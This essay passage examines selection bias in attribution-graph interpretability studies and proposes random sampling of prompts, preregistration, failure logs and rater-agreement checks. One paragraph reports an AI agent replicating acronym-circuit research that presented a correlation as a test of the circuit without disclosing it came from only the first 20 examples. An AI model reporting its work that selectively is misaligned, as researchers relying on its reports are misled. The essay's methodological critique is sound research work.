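| This is a single, brief case study | Kept; they say that one inference can support only "local" trust |
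| The case is simple, with "textbook" symptoms | Omitted |
| A similar medical prompt gave a less clear graph | Omitted |
| The highlighted examples are successes and a biased sample | Omitted |
| The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts | Omitted |

Queloz and Beckmann use the example partly to show that researchers can, in principle, find sound circuitry. One success is enough to show that, so the omissions don't undermine this part of their argument.

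Selection may even strengthen the case for their main thesis, that language models are "polyphonic", meaning that many mechanisms of uneven reliability contribute to each answer. They cite the several paths in the Dallas and addition graphs as evidence. If researchers favoured simple graphs and still found parallel paths, typical prompts probably involve at least as many. However, some of the apparent variety may come from feature splitting in the transcoder.

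The omissions matter more for the claim about trust. Queloz and Beckmann write that the graph can warrant trust for "this type of diagnosis in that type of case", which extends beyond the one prompt. They require that sound circuitry be present, that the case activate it correctly, and that it control the answer. Trust beyond the one prompt also requires evidence about the range of cases in which these conditions hold. The graph and the intervention provide evidence that the conditions hold on one prompt, but not evidence about that range. Queloz and Beckmann also argue that a model may use different circuits for the same task on different occasions.

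In the original analysis, the pregnancy features were by far the strongest input to the preeclampsia features, followed by the blood pressure features, and the other symptoms contributed more weakly. The model might therefore respond differently to a patient whose blood pressure was less obviously high, even if her other symptoms were the same, but the graph can't show whether it would.

The success rate would also matter to the imagined doctor, who can't choose only patients whose cases produce readable graphs. Lindsey and colleagues warn against taking their case study as a sign that interpretability tools are advanced enough for people to trust models' medical answers without a human expert. Queloz and Beckmann do not repeat that warning.

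## How prompts could be sampled and failures counted

A doctor deciding whether to rely on attribution graphs needs to know how often they work on cases like hers. Researchers could help her in several ways. The easiest is to add a few numbers or links to a paper, but the most informative would take weeks of reading.

### Scores, galleries and logs

The easiest remedy is to report the automatic scores of each showcase graph. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* does this for two circuits about capitals, with an average replacement score of 0.53 and an average completeness score of 0.83. Ameisen and colleagues also link to individual graphs with their scores.

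A score is hard to interpret without a comparison. If readers learned that the Dallas graph was more complete than 95% of graphs from a random sample (an invented figure), they would know not to expect most other graphs to be as complete. Software could make that comparison without anyone reading another graph. But a high rank would not show that a person could explain the graph.

A gallery of randomly chosen examples lets readers see what typical results look like. In the methods paper, Ameisen and colleagues display 50 randomly chosen features from each of their two models, in addition to the features in their case studies.

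The nearest equivalent for graphs is much smaller than the random sample of features. An appendix links to the 18-layer model's graphs for the five random passages from the Pile, and to graphs for 16 of the curated prompts. Readers can therefore see random features from Claude 3.5 Haiku, but no graphs from that model for randomly chosen prompts.

Five graphs are too few to estimate a success rate. A method that works on 45% of such passages would fail on five in a row about one time in twenty. Readers also have to interpret the linked graphs themselves, which may take an hour or two for each one. A gallery of 20 graphs with labels and a short verdict on each would be much more useful.

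Researchers could also log every graph when they generate it, noting the prompt, the time they spent and why they kept or dropped it. This would make clear what counted as one attempt. Of the studies discussed above, Mazur and colleagues' comes closest, but its main text gives round totals, not an entry for each graph.

A log can't correct for which prompts the researchers chose to try. If they tried only prompts about famous cities, an accurate log would give the success rate only for those prompts.

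### Lists fixed in advance

Researchers who publish their list of prompts before computing any graphs can't quietly drop a difficult one later. This is a form of preregistration. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) reports that major machine-learning conferences had already hosted several workshops on preregistered research.

Some recent studies of models' internal mechanisms have adopted the practice. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), which examines sign errors in mathematics, divides its data into a discovery set and a held-out set. The researchers used the discovery set to decide which layers to test. For each of five models, they fixed those choices, their predictions and their numerical pass marks before they had any held-out results.

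Attribution-graph researchers could explore the Dallas prompt freely, settle on a procedure, and then apply it unchanged to prompts they had not yet seen.

Preregistration also gives researchers a place to report failures. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a study of intermediate values inside language models, lists the status and outcome of every analysis. It labels one preregistered result "unclear" because a gain of 6.4 percentage points fell short of the required 8.25, and another "unscorable" because a sanity check failed.

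*Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of the rules that models keep or lose during training, likewise never counts an unscoreable prediction as a pass or a failure. Attribution-graph studies need a similar distinction. A graph full of error nodes is a failure when researchers measure the method's success rate, but it is unscoreable when they measure how often a mechanism operates.

*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merging models, reports that 7 of its 14 original predictions held, 4 failed and 3 had split results. Readers would have had a very different impression if it had mentioned only the seven that held. This count doesn't show that preregistration caused the researchers to report their failures, since people who choose to preregister may be more candid anyway. Measuring the effect of preregistration would require comparing similar studies with and without it.

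Preregistration also has a weakness, which is that the plan's date can be hard to verify. For *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), the researchers recorded when they froze their plan only in a private repository, with no independent timestamp. They published a digital fingerprint of the plan, which lets readers check that a copy is unaltered but not when the plan was written. A public registry would solve this by providing an independent timestamp.

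A badly chosen question is harder to guard against. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) describes two results that were correctly computed but answered the wrong question. Outside readers of late drafts caught both errors. In attribution-graph studies, a loose definition of success could cause the same problem. If the definition let the Aunt Sally graph count as a full explanation, researchers might preregister a study carefully and still count the wrong thing.

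Machine learning also has venues for negative results, such as the workshop Insights from Negative Results in NLP, which suit a failure interesting enough for its own paper. A set of 75 graphs that made no sense, for reasons nobody could identify, would fit better in a table alongside the 25 successes.

### One hundred prompts

The following design is an illustration rather than a published proposal, although it borrows from several studies.

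Researchers choose four types of prompt: two-step factual questions, arithmetic word problems, encyclopaedia passages, and requests to a chat assistant. They draw 25 of each at random from larger existing collections and publish the list of prompts before computing any graphs. For each prompt, they name a plausible alternative to the model's answer and trace the first token at which the two differ.

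Two raters who did not choose the prompts then read every graph separately, for up to two hours each. They use a written standard:

- Explained: the rater can describe a path from the prompt to the output that accounts for why the model preferred its answer to the alternative, and all the planned interventions have the predicted effects.
- Partly explained: the path lacks a necessary step, or only some of the interventions succeed.
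- Not explained: everything else, including graphs that the software could not produce and graphs that the rater gave up on.

The comparison with an alternative makes the standard stricter. For example, the original graph for the World War II question would count as partly explained at best, because it doesn't show why the model answered 1945 rather than another year.

The raters would write down the interventions and their predicted effects before anyone runs them. The researchers would choose the layers and strengths using practice prompts and then keep them fixed, as in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, whereas Ameisen and colleagues typically pick the layers with the largest effect. The researchers would also run each intervention on matched random features, as Birardi and Paulo did.

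#### Do the raters agree?

The share of graphs on which two raters agree can be misleading, because they would sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *A* is the observed agreement and *C* is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*).

Suppose each rater calls 25 of the 100 graphs "explained", and they give the same verdict on 86. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would be expected to agree on 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5% of the graphs. Kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.625) / 0.375, or about 0.63, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance.

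Tan and colleagues provide a partial precedent. They used language models to locate errors, and the models agreed within three tokens in more than 86% of cases on every benchmark. People approved more than 86% of the proposals that had majority support. However, they were checking a proposed answer, which makes agreement easier than working independently. They also judged where the error occurred, not whether a graph explained it.

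If the raters disagree, they can discuss the graph and settle on a final verdict, but they should publish their original verdicts too.

#### What the results would show

The table gives invented results, with 95% Wilson intervals for the share of graphs explained.

| Type of prompt | Explained | Partly explained | Not explained | Interval for "explained" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step factual questions | 13 | 6 | 6 | 33% to 70% |
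| Arithmetic word problems | 7 | 7 | 11 | 14% to 48% |
| Encyclopaedia passages | 4 | 8 | 13 | 6% to 35% |
| Chat requests | 1 | 5 | 19 | 1% to 20% |
| All 100 | 25 | 26 | 49 | 18% to 34% |

The overall success rate is a quarter, as in the original papers, but readers can now see that the explanations succeeded for about half of the factual questions and almost none of the chat requests. They can also see that the rate would double to 51% if partial explanations counted as successes.

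The intervals for single types are wide. In the sample, the method worked better on factual questions than on arithmetic, but a difference of 13 to 7 could plausibly be due to chance. The researchers would need four times as many prompts to make these intervals about half as wide.

A type with no successes at all would still be informative. If the true success rate is *r*, the chance of failing on all *n* prompts is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, which is approximately

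*r* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, 30 failures in 30 tries are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 10%. Researchers could then say that the method rarely works on such prompts, but not that it never does.

#### What it would cost

Lindsey and colleagues report one to two hours per graph. At that rate, one rater would need 100 to 200 hours for 100 graphs, or two and a half to five working weeks. Two raters who each covered all 100 graphs would need 200 to 400 hours in total, and the interventions would take more time.

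This estimate is uncertain because their figure is for cases where the method works. Raters might abandon a hopeless graph after ten minutes or puzzle over it for much longer. The two-hour limit would still cap the reading at 200 hours per rater.

Reading the graphs is a substantial cost even for a group that can afford to train a transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one for an open model with 9 billion parameters takes about 3,844 hours on an H100, a chip widely used for AI. An hour of a researcher's time costs much more than an hour on that chip, so reading the graphs could cost as much as the training.

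If the second rater read only a random sample of 30 graphs, the total time would fall to between 130 and 260 hours, but the estimate of agreement would be less precise. A smaller study of 25 prompts of one type would take one rater 25 to 50 hours. Its interval would be wide, but it would apply to a defined class of prompts.

### Letting software label the graphs

Automated annotation could reduce the time spent labelling features. The system built by Patel and colleagues costs about $0.05 for a heavily pruned graph and $0.60 for a denser one, so labelling all 100 graphs would cost between $5 and $60. But the system only labels and groups features, so someone still has to decide whether the result explains the output.

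Sensible labels can also mislead that person into accepting a path that doesn't make sense, because the system ignores each feature's layer, position in the prompt and influence on other features.

Patel and colleagues told the annotating model to produce a "cohesive" graph that highlights the prompt's main meaning, and to drop groups with no clear connection to the prompt's reasoning or the predicted output. These instructions make sense for a tool that suggests hypotheses, but in a study of failures they could make a confusing graph look clearer than it is. Features that don't fit an explanation may be the best evidence that it is wrong.

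Automatic scoring also needs checking. Patel and colleagues used software to compare words in the labels and determine whether a group for the intermediate step was present. The software wrongly matched "University" with "University of Budapest" and failed to match "Portuguese" with "Portugal". They corrected such errors by hand.

Handing the whole study to an AI agent could reintroduce selection. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an agent asked to replicate research on how a model completes acronyms. Its report gave a correlation as a test of the circuit without mentioning that the agent had calculated it from only the first 20 examples. A separate evaluation system exposed the error by running the test on the full dataset.

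A reasonable compromise would be to let software draft the labels and have people make the judgements. The raters could also label 20 randomly chosen graphs from scratch to see how often the automatic labels changed their verdicts.

Cheap annotation makes a fixed list of prompts more important. At five cents a graph, searching a thousand prompts for a striking example costs $50. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that preregistration is more necessary when an experiment costs almost nothing, because expense no longer discourages people from repeating it until it works.

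### Objections to sampling

Some researchers worry that preregistration would discourage exploration. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) warns that preregistration may bias the field towards confirming existing hypotheses. In the paper's dialogue, one speaker replies that researchers can update a plan as they go and that not all research would need one.

This worry is weaker when researchers fix only the prompts in advance. Lindsey and colleagues want to examine a model with as few assumptions as possible, and they could do that on a random prompt as well as on a chosen one. They would have to commit to reporting the outcome, but they wouldn't have to guess the mechanism beforehand.

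Another objection is that predictions on random text are dull, such as "luck" after "Good". Filters help only partly. Patel and colleagues filtered their Wikipedia sample and kept only a few percent of the candidates, but one of those prompts still ends with "future deep", which the model completes with "space".

A success rate calculated after such filtering would apply to only a few percent of the words in Wikipedia. That is acceptable if researchers publish the filtering rules and apply them before computing any graphs. They could also keep the dull predictions and report them separately, since someone auditing a model for hidden problems can't skip a prompt just because it looks dull.

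It is also true that no population of prompts is natural. The 100 prompts above include equal numbers of factual questions and chat requests only because the design calls for them. But when researchers publish results by type, readers can apply their own weights. If encyclopaedia text made up 70% of someone's prompts and the other types 10% each, the invented results would imply an overall rate of

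0.7 × 16% + 0.1 × (52% + 28% + 4%) ≈ 20%.

A reader interested only in chat requests could ignore the other rows. Such adjustments are impossible with a single figure for an undescribed set of prompts.

A success rate will also become out of date when researchers train a better transcoder. If they keep a fixed list of prompts, they can measure the improvement by testing the new transcoder on the same list. Suppose the number of explained prompts rises from 25 to 35. The new transcoder might have gained 10 and lost none, or gained 18 and lost 8. In the second case, users would want to know which explanations had disappeared and why.

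If developers use the same list of prompts repeatedly, they may end up adjusting their tools to it, as they may have done with the Dallas prompt. To avoid this, they could draw new prompts by the same rule for each final test.

The most difficult objection is that raters may find a story in any graph. Two raters could agree on the same wrong story, so a high kappa wouldn't rule this out. The interventions provide some protection, and decoys would provide more. Researchers could shuffle the feature labels within each of 20 additional graphs and mix these graphs with the real ones. The raters would know that some graphs were decoys but not which ones.

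Suppose the raters find a convincing path in 20% of the decoys and, before any interventions, in 40% of the real graphs. If they always recognise a meaningful graph and are fooled by meaningless real graphs as often as by decoys, the share of real graphs that are meaningful is

(0.40 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 25%.

Shuffled labels may be easier to spot than the subtler errors in real graphs, so the true share could be even lower. The 20 decoys would add 20 to 40 hours of reading for each rater.
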